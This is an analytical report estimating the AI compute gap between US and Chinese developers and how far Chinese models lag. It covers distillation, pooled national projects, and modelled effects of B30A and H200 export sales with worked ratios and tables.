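Pilz and Khan estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic each have about 1.8 million B300e, compared with 350,000 for Seed, the ByteDance division that builds its AI models, and 35,000 for DeepSeek. Companies don't publish full counts of the chips they use, so the ratio between leading US and Chinese companies is uncertain, with an 80% range of 6 to 18. A 90% range, as used for smuggled and rented chips in earlier sections, would be roughly 5 to 21. The ratio is for processing speed, and it falls to 6.2 when measured by memory bandwidth.

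ByteDance accounts for more than half of the Chinese companies' combined 650,000 B300e. The other four average only 75,000, and the average US developer has 18 times as much. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on which companies one compares. OpenAI has about 5 times as much compute as Seed and about 50 times as much as DeepSeek. Parrack's ratio of 3.5 to 1 between a leading US developer and a Chinese counterpart is lower than both, but fairly close to the ratio for Seed.

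Two other estimates roughly agree with the figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. To reach 1.8 million B300e a year later, its compute would have had to grow about 2.5-fold, a little slower than world AI compute has been growing. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. Pilz and Khan's total for Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad, is similar to the OpenAI figure, at about 2.0 million B300e.

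The figure for DeepSeek could soon be out of date. DeepSeek planned to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in one data centre, which would add about 80,000 H100e, or roughly 33,000 B300e. This would almost double its compute but raise the average of the five Chinese companies by only about 5%.

### How far Chinese models trail

Analysts measure the lag in months by finding the first American model that scored as well as a given Chinese model and comparing their release dates. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, did this in spring 2026 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it judged the most capable Chinese model to date. CAISI ran nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Digital Today reports that DeepSeek's model, released in April 2026, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, so the lag was eight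 months.

| Source | Period | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to late 2025 | Best Chinese and best US models | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI | Spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading US models | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months on average |
| Freedom Frequency | November 2026 | US and Chinese developers | 6 to 9 months |
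| Ahmed | November 2026 | Chinese models and their competitors | up to 9 months |

The four-month figure covers models from any country whose weights anyone can download. It is relevant to China because the strongest open-weight models have mostly been Chinese. It also shows how unreliable it can be to convert a capability gap into months. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The best models had been gaining 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that pace 8 points is about seven months of progress. A gap of only four months means that the leading models were improving faster than usual in early 2026, or that the timing of releases happened to shorten the gap.

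The lag shrinks when a strong Chinese model comes out and then grows until the next one. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking of text models and cost 40% less. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that a US lead of six to twelve months might have collapsed. But Opus 4.8 was no longer Anthropic's best model. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, but it beat the newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

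By December the mood had reversed. Qi Ruifeng, a Chinese AI entrepreneur writing on the news site ifeng.com, noted that no Chinese model was in the top ten of an index published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, and Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was twelfth with 47. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the previous version of the index. Some of the drop came from changes to the test, to which Artificial Analysis had added practical software engineering, scientific research tasks and more questions that it keeps private. Qi thinks the new version is a fairer measure of what matters now, and that older benchmarks may have understated the gap.

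Private questions matter because developers can't train models on them, deliberately or by accident. CAISI kept two of its nine benchmarks private for the same reason. A comparison based on public tests could therefore make a follower look closer to the leader than it is. Comparisons of released models also leave out any that companies withhold. Parrack mentions, for example, that OpenAI cancelled a release in September 2026 over safety concerns.

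Scores can also suggest that there is hardly any gap. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found a difference of only 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models (Caixin Global, 2026). Converting that percentage into months requires knowing how fast scores on the test are rising. A Brookings commentary goes further and argues that two countries only months apart are effectively tied, and that the rate of progress deserves as much attention as the gap on a given day. That is reasonable for a technology that takes decades to spread, but less convincing if the leader's models speed up its own research, because a small lead could then grow.

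### Why a tenfold compute gap leaves a lag of months

A compute gap can also be expressed as a time lag. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. At that pace, a tenfold gap equals about 20 months of growth. The table gives Pilz and Khan's estimates in H100e and shows roughly when OpenAI had the same amount of compute, assuming steady growth over those two years.

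| Developer | H100e in late 2026 | When OpenAI had as much |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's Seed | 810,000–880,000 | mid-2025 |
| Average of the top five Chinese developers | 300,000–325,000 | autumn 2024 |
| DeepSeek | 81,000–88,000 | before the end of 2023 |

DeepSeek is about three years behind OpenAI in compute, but its model was only eight months behind. Something other than compute must account for the difference of more than two years.

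Part of the explanation is that final training runs use only a small share of a large company's compute. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and development in 2025, and about a tenth of its research spending in 2024 went on final training runs. If those shares still hold, its final runs use about 5% of its compute, or 86,000 B300e running all year. ByteDance's Seed could match that with a quarter of its chips, but DeepSeek would need two and a half times as many chips as it has. The small share can therefore explain ByteDance's position but not DeepSeek's.

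DeepSeek and other small developers also need less compute for the same result. Qi credits Chinese companies with better algorithms, model designs and engineering, which let them come close to American models without American companies' resources. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a House committee that China's AI industry as a whole was more focused on goals such as efficient models than on a single race to human-level AI. American companies can adopt a better method too and apply it to ten times as many chips, so efficiency alone doesn't favour the follower. The follower's main advantage is that it builds a model of a given quality months after the leader, when published research and the leader's example have already shown what works.

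Followers can also learn from the leader's models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This replaces some of the most compute-intensive parts of research, such as generating artificial training data and finding by trial and error which data helps. American companies accuse Chinese rivals of distilling their models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) names distillation and gaps in the export rules as reasons Chinese developers have kept up, though Anthropic competes with those developers and favours tighter controls.

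Prominent US developers have also built products on Chinese open models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026). Starting from a free model saves these companies money but does little to improve the best American models, so it doesn't cancel out the benefit that followers get from distillation.

Nobody has published a good estimate of how many months distillation takes off China's lag. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) may offer the most useful way to think about it. It divides Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and a US-derived part, which includes smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the help that Chinese researchers get from using American models. If the US-derived part is large, the lag would stay at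 several months however many chips American companies had, because Chinese models would improve whenever American ones did. In that case, the lag could also grow quickly if American companies found a way to stop the copying.

American companies are trying to limit distillation, and Ahmed lists this crackdown among the reasons Chinese models may fall further behind. The low ranking of Kimi K3.1 Pro could be due to the crackdown, the change in the test, the timing of American releases or the growing compute gap, and the ranking alone can't show which. In *Global Compute and National Security*, Egan (2025) expected compute to widen the gap between models.

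### Fewer companies, experiments and users

The large compute gap has had a modest effect on the best models, which fits a May 2025 RAND commentary by Lennart Heim. He argued that a shortage of chips limits how many leading companies, experiments and users a country can support more than it holds back any one training run.

Heim expected China to match American models during 2025, but in Epoch AI's data, every leading model since 2023 has come from the US and the gap has never been shorter than four months. The rest of his argument is harder to check. By Pilz and Khan's figures, American companies use enough compute for nine developers the size of OpenAI, while Chinese companies use enough for one. China instead has at least half a dozen much smaller developers, several of which have produced models within months of the best. The Stanford index lists 50 leading models from the US and 30 from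 China, a much smaller difference than the one in compute.

Heim also expected a shortage of compute to raise Chinese developers' costs, because they would spread their fixed costs over less output. Chinese prices don't show this disadvantage yet. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it on price and performance, on five of seven benchmarks. V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. A low price may mean that the company is efficient or that it accepts a low profit to win customers, and it doesn't show how many customers the company has enough chips to serve.

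The shortage probably matters most in limiting how many users Chinese companies can serve. Heim suggested thinking of AI systems as virtual employees, whose number depends directly on a country's compute. With ten times the compute, the US could employ ten times as many of them in fields such as drug discovery and logistics. This comparison assumes that each country's chips run its own models, but Bresnick points out that American data centres also run Chinese open-weight models for their customers. Chinese developers can therefore reach more users than their own chips could serve. China's economy gains little from this, however, because the work these models do mostly benefits whoever pays for the American chips.

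Chinese developers describe chips as their main constraint. Before the H20 ban of 2025, DeepSeek's chief executive said that the company had never lacked money and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", in a remark quoted by IFP. Leaders at Alibaba and Tencent have spoken publicly about limited access, according to Feith. In 2026 a group of writers and researchers spent ten days visiting prominent Chinese AI companies, including Moonshot. One of them wrote in Understanding AI that the trip had left them convinced that compute shortages were holding back the country's AI.

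Executives have some reason to exaggerate, because complaints about chips can excuse a weak product or support the case for lifting the controls. American supporters of export controls also have a reason to collect these complaints. But the complaints match what the companies have done. Tencent's capital spending fell because it couldn't get chips, Huawei raised prices and still couldn't meet demand, and ByteDance rented computing power as far away as Norway.

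### If AI does more of the research

Parrack argues that the compute gap may have a larger effect in future than it has had so far. His essay considers whether the US has enough of a lead over China to slow down its most advanced AI research for the sake of safety. He thinks it does, because its real advantage is a compute lead worth several years. Its research lead is worth only a few months and could disappear suddenly if China stole a model or copied the methods behind it.

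The argument is that a lead in chips increasingly becomes a lead in research speed as AI systems take over more of the research. When people do the work, a developer needs both talented staff and chips for their experiments, and China has plenty of talented staff. AI researchers also run on chips, so a developer with more compute can run more of them at once.

Research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, because some steps have to wait for others. Parrack estimates that a developer with 3.5 times the compute of its rival might do research 1.9 times as fast if their models are equally good. That is close to a square-root rule, in which four times the compute gives twice the speed. Applying the same rule to Pilz and Khan's estimates gives:

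- OpenAI against Seed, with 5.1 times the compute: about 2.3 times as fast
- the average US developer against the average Chinese one, with 10.5 times the compute: about 3.3 times as fast

If American research moved 3.3 times as fast, a Chinese developer working entirely on its own would make less than four months' progress while its American rival made a year's, and the lag would grow by more than eight months every year. The lag didn't grow that fast between 2023 and 2025, when it averaged seven months. One possible reason is that AI did little of the research in those years. Another is that Chinese developers weren't working on their own. If copying continues to make up the difference, faster American research will also speed up Chinese progress. Qi, on the Chinese side, similarly suspects that AI systems improving their own successors may become more important to the American lead than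 either chips or distillation.

Parrack's second point concerns the compute left over for everything else. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and the US 9, and China puts half of its unit into research:

US compute left after matching China's research: 9 − 0.5 = 8.5

8.5 ÷ 0.5 = 17

The US would then have 17 times as much compute as China for running AI in its economy and armed forces. Using Pilz and Khan's ratio of 8.1 to 1 instead of 9 to 1 lowers this to about 15 times. Both figures assume that the US matches China's research effort only once. If each of the five leading US developers separately matched it, the US advantage in the remaining compute would fall to about 11 to 1.

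Parrack also writes that each leading US developer could match this Chinese research using a small fraction of its own compute. That is true if the Chinese effort is divided among rival companies, since half of Seed's compute is a tenth of OpenAI's. But half of all China's compute is about 1.0 million B300e, more than half of OpenAI's total.

### Could China pool its chips?

China could therefore try to overcome its disadvantage by combining its companies' chips in one national project while American companies kept competing with each other. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that the compute concentrated in a single project is what matters. In its scenario, China has 15% of the world's advanced compute and puts two thirds of it into one national project.

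The table shows how large a Chinese project could be at different degrees of pooling. The last column compares that size with the roughly 0.9 million B300e that OpenAI would have for research if research still used half of its compute.

| What China pools | B300e | Compared with OpenAI's total | Compared with OpenAI's research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips the state can already assign | about 46,000 | 0.03 times | 0.05 times |
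| Everything its top five developers have | 650,000 | 0.4 times | 0.7 times |
| Two thirds of all its compute | 1.3 million | 0.7 times | 1.5 times |
| All its compute, including rented chips | 2.0 million | 1.1 times | 2.2 times |

Merging China's top five developers wouldn't be enough to overtake OpenAI, even if they stopped serving customers and used every chip for research. To get ahead, China would have to take chips from the rest of its economy. ChinaTalk estimates that about three quarters of China's compute goes to running models for chatbots, businesses, recommendations and surveillance. A project using two thirds of the national total would force many of those services to shut down, and the companies would lose the revenue that pays for new chips.

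If China did this anyway, a project with 1.5 times OpenAI's research compute would progress about 1.2 times as fast as OpenAI, by Parrack's rule. Starting eight months behind and without copying anything, it would need more than three years to catch up. Pooling all of China's compute would make the project 1.5 times as fast and shorten that to about 16 months. Both estimates assume that OpenAI's compute grows no faster than China's, but in 2026 OpenAI's grew about 2.5-fold while China's grew less than twofold. At those rates, the smaller project would lose its compute advantage in little more than a year, when it would still have most of the eight-month lag to make up.

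The real project would also be weaker than you would expect from its total compute. A third of the compute in the last row is in foreign data centres, and the November 2026 rule may cut off access to it. Much of the rest is H20s and Ascends spread over many sites. These chips are hard to combine in one training run, although they could be used for separate experiments. Copying would help the project, but Chinese companies already benefit from it without pooling their compute.

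The objection succeeds against one part of Parrack's case. If American companies slowed their research while China pooled its chips, a single US developer could no longer count on being ahead in compute. The US as a whole would still have about eight times as much as China, and combining the compute of two companies the size of OpenAI would be enough to exceed China's total. That would require a political agreement between competing companies and their government, and we can't tell from chip counts whether they could reach one in time.

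## Models of how fast the lead would shrink if exports were allowed

Buying American chips would add to China's stock much faster than Chinese factories can, while pooling would only rearrange the chips it already has. In late 2025 the Institute for Progress modelled unrestricted sales of the B30A (the half-speed Blackwell that Nvidia planned for China) and the older H200. Like the 31-to-1 estimate, these models compare the computing power each country gains in one year, so they exaggerate how fast the total lead would shrink.

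### Nine scenarios from one formula

One formula fits all nine B30A scenarios. Its three inputs are measured in B300-equivalents (B300e) by total processing performance (TPP). P is the planned US output of 6.89 million, D is the Chinese output of 167,000, and X is the American compute that reaches China. US buyers get 75% of the American chips that don't go to China.

If supply is inelastic, every chip sold to China is lost to another buyer:

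ratio = 0.75 × (P − X) ÷ (D + X)

If supply is elastic, chipmakers produce the Chinese orders on top of what they had planned, and everyone else gets as many chips as before:

ratio = 0.75 × P ÷ (D + X)

Suppose China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned 4.34 million B300e, or 1.13 million, and supply is inelastic:

0.75 × (6.89 − 1.13) ÷ (0.167 + 1.13) ≈ 3.3

| American chips that reach China | X (B300e) | Ratio, elastic supply | Ratio, inelastic supply |
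|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 31 | 31 |
| 4% of all output, smuggled | 276,000 | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| 26% of Nvidia's output | 1.13 million | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 45% of Nvidia's output | 1.95 million | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 45% of all US makers' output | 3.10 million | 1.6 | 0.9 |

In the last cell, China gains about 1.1 times as much compute as the US. That scenario requires even Google and Amazon, which normally rent out their chips, to sell them to Chinese companies or build large data centres in China.

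IFP's description of the elastic version of that scenario contains an error. It says US makers would sell China 31% of their planned output, but that would give a ratio of 2.2, and the published ratio of 1.6 requires 45%. The 31% is China's share of the enlarged total (45 ÷ 145), and IFP gives the same figure in its next sentence as China's share of revenue.

IFP chose the shares by analogy with past sales to China. Nvidia earned 26% of its revenue there before the 2022 export controls. The 45% share is based on sales of chipmaking equipment in 2024, when Chinese companies were stockpiling it and several American and allied suppliers earned well over 40% of their revenue in China.

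There is more direct evidence for the smuggling share. IFP divided CNAS's estimate of the chips smuggled in 2024 by that year's US output, treating every smuggled chip as an H100. Correcting for the slower A100s lowers the share from 4% to 2.9%, while using Epoch AI's higher estimate for the same year raises it to 4.5%. If supply is inelastic, these shares give ratios of about 14 and 10, compared with IFP's 11. IFP's assumption for 2026 amounts to roughly half a gigawatt of servers, which is plausible given that Nanos and colleagues say more than 1.5 gigawatts reached China over a longer period.

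### Why the first chips matter most

China's own output is so small that 167,000 B300e of imports would double its new compute and halve the ratio. That is about 334,000 B30As, or 2.4% of planned US output. With elastic supply, successive batches of that size would have less and less effect:

| Batches sold | Ratio | Fall from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.9 | |
| 1 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| 2 | 10.3 | 5.2 |
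| 3 | 7.7 | 2.6 |

In the same calculation, the estimate of Chinese production hardly matters once exports are large. Without exports, the two Huawei forecasts behind IFP's average give ratios of 56 and 22. If China bought 45% of Nvidia's output and supply was inelastic, they would give 1.8 and 1.7. The result then depends almost entirely on the share China buys, which IFP had to estimate from analogies.

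The model's conclusion also doesn't depend on exports leaving Chinese chipmaking unharmed. Supporters of exports argue that American chips would take customers from Huawei and slow its growth. IFP replies that memory and factory capacity, not demand, limit Huawei's output, and that Beijing would guarantee it customers anyway. But even if Chinese production fell to zero, the elastic ratio with China buying 26% of Nvidia's output would be 4.6 instead of 4.0. Any benefit to the US lead from weakening Huawei would have to come in later years.

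If supply is inelastic, China would have to buy 41% of all planned US output to gain as much computing power as the United States, or 73% if supply is elastic.

### The H200 estimates

IFP repeated the exercise in December for the H200, starting from its newer no-export ratios of 21 in FP8 and 49 in FP4. It also assumed weaker Chinese demand. H200s are worse value than Blackwells, so it assumed that the same money would buy 70% as much compute and that Beijing would pay no more than $15 billion in subsidies.

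The 70% comes from the cost of building a training cluster with the same arithmetic speed as one made of B300s. IFP divides the cost of the B300 cluster into servers, networking and energy. Its B30A multipliers, and H200 multipliers worked out from its server prices and specifications, give these costs:

| | Share of B300 cluster's cost | B30A | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 71% | 1.1 times | 1.23 times |
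| Networking | 19% | 2 times | 2.25 times |
| Energy | 10% | 0.8 times | 1.5 times |
| Whole cluster | | 1.24 times | 1.45 times |

A cluster that costs 1.45 times as much for the same speed gives 69% as much speed per dollar. Networking adds a lot to the cost of both B30A and H200 clusters, because slower chips mean more machines to connect. IFP thought subsidies could cover the B30A's extra cost but not all of the H200's.

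In its summary, IFP estimates that unrestricted H200 sales would cut the ratio of American to Chinese compute to between 6.7 and 1.2. In the body of the report, it gives two ranges, 4.0 to 1.3 and 6.7 to 2.1, and describes American companies as using FP4 in both. The first range must be for FP8, because FP4 increases American compute far more than Chinese. IFP doesn't explain why the lowest ratio is 1.2 in the summary but 1.3 in the body.

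The formula from the B30A scenarios comes close to the top of the FP8 range. Take 70% of the 1.13 million B300e from the 26% scenario, add smuggling at the earlier 4%, and use the 8-bit value of Chinese output, 250,000 B300e:

5.17 million ÷ (0.25 + 0.79 + 0.28 million) ≈ 3.9

This leaves out the subsidy, but it shows that the headline comparison is inconsistent, because the starting ratio of 21 assumes no smuggling while the H200 scenarios include some. Smuggling alone, at 4%, would reduce 21 to about 10. It would also reduce 49 to about 11, because smuggled Blackwells can use FP4 too. If smuggling continues either way, H200 sales on this scale would cut the ratio from about 10 to 4, rather than from 21.

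### A capped sale

A limit on quantity changes the result more than the choice of chip does. The licensing rule of January 2026 could permit up to about one million H200s, by IFP's estimate, which is close to one million H100e. IFP's October forecasts, converted to H100e by TPP, were 19.6 million for US buyers and 0.63 million for Chinese production. With elastic supply:

Without sales: 19.6 ÷ 0.63 ≈ 31

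With one million H200s: 19.6 ÷ (0.63 + 1.0) ≈ 12

One million H200s would be about 4% of planned US output, so selling them to China legally would have almost the same effect on the ratio as the smuggling scenario.

The estimates of Chinese production have changed since October 2025, and here they matter because the sale is small:

| Estimate of Chinese output in 2026 | H100e | Ratio without sales | Ratio with one million H200s |
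|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, March 2026 | 0.25 million | 78 | 16 |
| IFP, October 2025 | 0.63 million | 31 | 12 |
| Based on Epoch AI's 2026 study | 1.2 million | 16 | 9 |

The less China can make for itself, the more a given export reduces the lead. H200 sales should therefore matter more if Huawei is far behind than if it is catching up. In the policy debate, however, people who think Huawei is far behind often expect these sales to matter less than people who think it is catching up do.

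### The effect on total compute

A sale reduces the total lead more slowly because the total includes the chips China already has. ChinaTalk estimates that China had 2.8 million H100e at the end of 2025, including smuggled and rented chips. The five largest American owners had 14.2 million. Suppose that during 2026 US buyers gain 16 million and Chinese factories make 1.2 million, as in the earlier calculation of stocks and flows, and that smuggling and renting stay at the same level.

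| | Without sales | With one million H200s | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute added in 2026 | 16 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 13 | 16 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 7.3 | 45% |
| Total at the end of 2026 | 30.2 ÷ 4.0 ≈ 7.6 | 30.2 ÷ 5.0 ≈ 6.0 | 20% |

The total lead was about 5 to 1 at the start of the year. It would still grow to 6 to 1 with the sale, compared with 7.6 to 1 without it.

The larger B30A scenarios could make the total lead shrink. This table starts from IFP's fivefold lead at the end of 2025 and assumes inelastic supply:

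| American chips that reach China | Ratio of compute added in 2026 | Ratio of total compute at year's end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 9.5 |
| 4% of all output | 11.2 | 7.2 |
| 26% of Nvidia's output | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| 45% of Nvidia's output | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 45% of all US makers' output | 0.9 | 1.7 |

The US lead in total computing power shrinks only if the ratio of US to Chinese additions during the year is lower than the ratio of their totals at the start. On these numbers, that happens once China gets more than 11% of planned US output, or about 1.5 million B30As. Even in the most extreme scenario, China would need more years of such sales to match the US total.

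Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) compares the total compute installed in the US with all the compute available to Chinese companies over several years, under two scenarios. In the "transactional" scenario, the US government makes deals with China and channels Chinese demand for rented chips through large American cloud companies. In the other, it enforces limits on chip renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

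| Scenario | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

By 2030, strict enforcement more than triples the ratio if Chinese chipmaking disappoints, but raises it by only two thirds if chipmaking succeeds. As in IFP's shorter-term calculation, access to foreign chips matters less when China has more of its own. Epoch AI concludes that Huawei won't close the gap with Nvidia this decade, even if it and China's memory makers meet their targets, which is a reason to give the slow-growth column more weight. Rhodium Group also changes the rules on renting and smuggling between scenarios, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of chip exports.

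Chinese companies may also buy chips to replace ones they rent abroad, but IFP's formula counts every exported chip as an addition. If ByteDance bought a million chips and stopped renting a million similar ones in Malaysia, the compute located in China would rise, but the compute Chinese companies use would stay the same.

### Would China buy that many chips?

Reported orders give some evidence that Chinese companies would buy enough H200s to match IFP's lowest scenario for that chip. The scenario works out at about 2 million chips before any subsidy, and Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million by January 2026. The highest scenario would need about 5.5 million, and no reported orders come close.

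Even the 2 million may overstate real demand. During the chip shortage after the pandemic, customers ordered the same chips more than once to make sure they got enough, according to CNAS. Chinese companies that expect the US to reverse its policy have a similar reason to order early and in large quantities. The Chinese government also has to approve the imports, so it can hold purchases well below what Chinese companies want. Chinese regulators had already stopped companies from buying Nvidia's H20 and RTX Pro 6000D.

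The 45% analogy is weaker still. A chipmaking machine can stay useful for many years, but Nvidia now releases a new generation of AI chips about once a year, so a company that stockpiled several years' worth of B30As would be left with old chips.

Money is a tighter limit on exports than orders are. The next table prices all the exported compute as B30As, using IFP's estimates of $22,500 per chip and $293,000 per eight-chip server.

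| Share sold to China | B30As | Cost of chips | Cost of complete servers | Server power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% of Nvidia's output | 2.3 million | $51 billion | $83 billion | 1.8 GW |
| 45% of Nvidia's output | 3.9 million | $88 billion | $143 billion | 3.1 GW |
| 45% of all US makers' output | 6.2 million | $140 billion | $227 billion | 4.9 GW |

Rhodium Group expected Chinese companies to invest $139 billion in AI in 2026. The 26% scenario would take 60% of that for servers, not counting networking, buildings or any Chinese chips. The 45% scenarios would take more than the full $139 billion.

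Chinese spending would probably rise if companies could buy better chips, and the state could help too. CSIS's *Tokenpolitik* reports a $295 billion Chinese spending plan for AI infrastructure in 2026. That would fall short of the largest scenario if the money covers several years and includes power and buildings. IFP draws a comparison with electric vehicles, for which Beijing provided $45 billion in subsidies in 2023. The comparison suggests that China could afford IFP's 26% scenario, but it is weak evidence that China could afford the other two.

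China's current share of spending gives a more modest estimate. Chinese companies account for about 15% of the AI investment expected in the two countries in 2026. If they also bought 15% of Nvidia's output, the 2026 ratio would be about 6 to 1. This may be the best guess for unrestricted B30A sales, although it assumes that both countries spend the same proportion of their budgets on Nvidia chips.

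Electricity wouldn't be an obstacle. China has roughly 3,400 gigawatts of generating capacity, about two and a half times as much as the US, and added 370 gigawatts in 2024, according to the University of Washington's *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026). Even if cooling and other equipment doubled the server power in the largest scenario, the total would be under 10 gigawatts, less than 3% of what China added that year. Most of the new capacity was solar and wind, which don't run all the time, but the margin is very large. According to TIME, China's ready access to energy could become critical if relaxed export controls increased its stock of chips. Chinese companies with new chips are less likely than American ones to have to wait for power.

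### Would American buyers get fewer chips?

In the formula, the inelastic ratio equals the elastic ratio multiplied by the share of US output that doesn't go to China, so it is 4% lower if China gets 4% of the chips and 45% lower if China gets 45%. Elasticity barely changes the ratio when sales are small, but it still matters to American companies because they could lose those chips to China.

For most of 2026, the evidence suggested that chip supply could not grow quickly to meet extra demand. In May, CNAS described the allocation of chips as "zero-sum". TSMC's 3-nanometre lines went from about 70% of capacity in early 2025 to near or above 100% by the end of the year, partly because the company postponed maintenance. Building a new factory takes two to four years or longer, and TSMC and the main memory makers had invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. CNAS expected supply to stay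 tight at least until the end of 2026.

Even in a general shortage, some H200s sold to China might not take a chip from an American buyer. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026) separates H200s that Nvidia already had in its warehouses from those it would need to make.

Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025, and few customers outside China seemed to want them. Recorded sales of H100s and H200s had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Selling that stock to China would probably have taken few chips away from American buyers, so the elastic formula is the better one for these chips. However, the price of renting an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour to $4.00 during 2025, so the chips were clearly still useful, and some American companies might have bought them at the $27,000 price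 reportedly offered to Chinese customers.

New production is different. The H200 and Nvidia's B200 use the same kind of memory stack, six in an H200 and eight in a B200. If memory is the limiting part, the trade-off is:

100,000 H200s × 6 stacks ÷ 8 stacks = 75,000 B200s

A B200 does 8-bit calculations about 2.3 times as fast as an H200, so those 75,000 B200s have 1.7 times the computing power of the H200s that replace them. IFP calls this the maximum loss because it assumes that memory makers can't increase supply. Nvidia's shift of capacity away from the H200 in March supports the basic point that making H200s displaces other chips.

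IFP's inelastic formula subtracts one unit of compute from the American side for each unit China gains, but for newly made H200s it should subtract up to 1.7. The table applies both versions to 8-bit speeds and leaves out smuggling.

| New H200s for China | Elastic supply | US loses 1 unit per unit exported | US loses 1.7 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 8.0 | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| 5.5 million | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

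The correction is small for a capped sale, but in the largest H200 scenario it would eliminate the American lead in new compute. IFP thinks chipmakers are unlikely to make that many H200s, because they probably earn more from using the same capacity to make Blackwells.

By late November 2026 the shortage was less clear. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a surplus that had appeared within weeks. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) wrote that SpaceX had cut its rents for Blackwell chips by nearly 30% and that Anthropic had handed chips back. Parekh also suggested that the new limits on Chinese rentals could make more chips available to American developers.

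The surplus could support either side of the argument. If it appeared because Chinese customers had to leave, then Chinese and American companies had been competing for the same chips. But if American demand had weakened, selling some of the unsold servers to China would take little away from American companies. A few weeks of rental prices are too little evidence to tell which explanation is right, and they don't show that TSMC or the memory makers have spare capacity.

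A power shortage could also mean that exporting chips takes less computing power away from the US after 2026. The University of Washington article cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that the US will be 47 gigawatts short of power by 2028. If an American company has no electricity to run a chip, exporting it would not reduce US compute in the short term. China would still gain the chip's full computing power, so unless the sale was very large, the ratio of US to Chinese compute would fall almost as far as if supply were inelastic.

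## What happened when exports were allowed, and the dispute over its meaning

The US government let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 to China in July 2025 and approved the more powerful H200 that December. Chinese companies received very few of either chip. IFP had assumed in its models that the Chinese government would help companies buy American chips, but it mostly stopped them.

### The H20 in 2025

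Nvidia took a charge of more than $5 billion after the H20 ban of April 2025, according to Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025). In July, after Jensen Huang met President Trump, the company said the government had promised to license the chip again. The administration then announced that it would take 15% of the proceeds. Fortune (2025) reported in late August that no regulation had followed and that Nvidia had made no H20 sales to China in its latest quarter. Nvidia thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of the chips the next quarter if the "geopolitical" issues went away.

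Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the next quarter, according to a summary of its earnings call on the website VectorShift. At an assumed $10,000 a chip, that would be 5,000 chips, or 750 H100e, compared with the about 1.5 million H20s that Chinese buyers had bought before the ban. The sales were less than 0.1% of the $57 billion in revenue that Nvidia (2025) reported for the quarter.

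Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told analysts that "sizable purchase orders never materialized" for the H20, according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). She blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China. If Chinese chips had already replaced the H20, selling it would add little to China's compute. But if Beijing was holding back companies that still wanted it, sales could pick up as soon as Beijing changed its policy.

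Politics was probably the bigger cause. Black-market sales had surged during the H20 ban, so demand was strong just before legal sales resumed. Chinese regulators then told companies to stop buying H20s.

### The H200 in 2026

On 8 December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The chips had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). In January the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications case by case.

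Its January rule also limited Chinese customers to half as many H200s as Nvidia sold in the United States, according to Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers. They thought the rule could allow as many as 2 million chips, while IFP put the ceiling near one million and CNAS near 890,000. Ceilings that high make sense only if the limit counts American purchases from earlier years, because H200 sales had nearly stopped by the end of 2025.

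The licences were more restrictive. By May the US had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. With a reported cap of 75,000 chips per customer, they could buy up to 750,000 in total.

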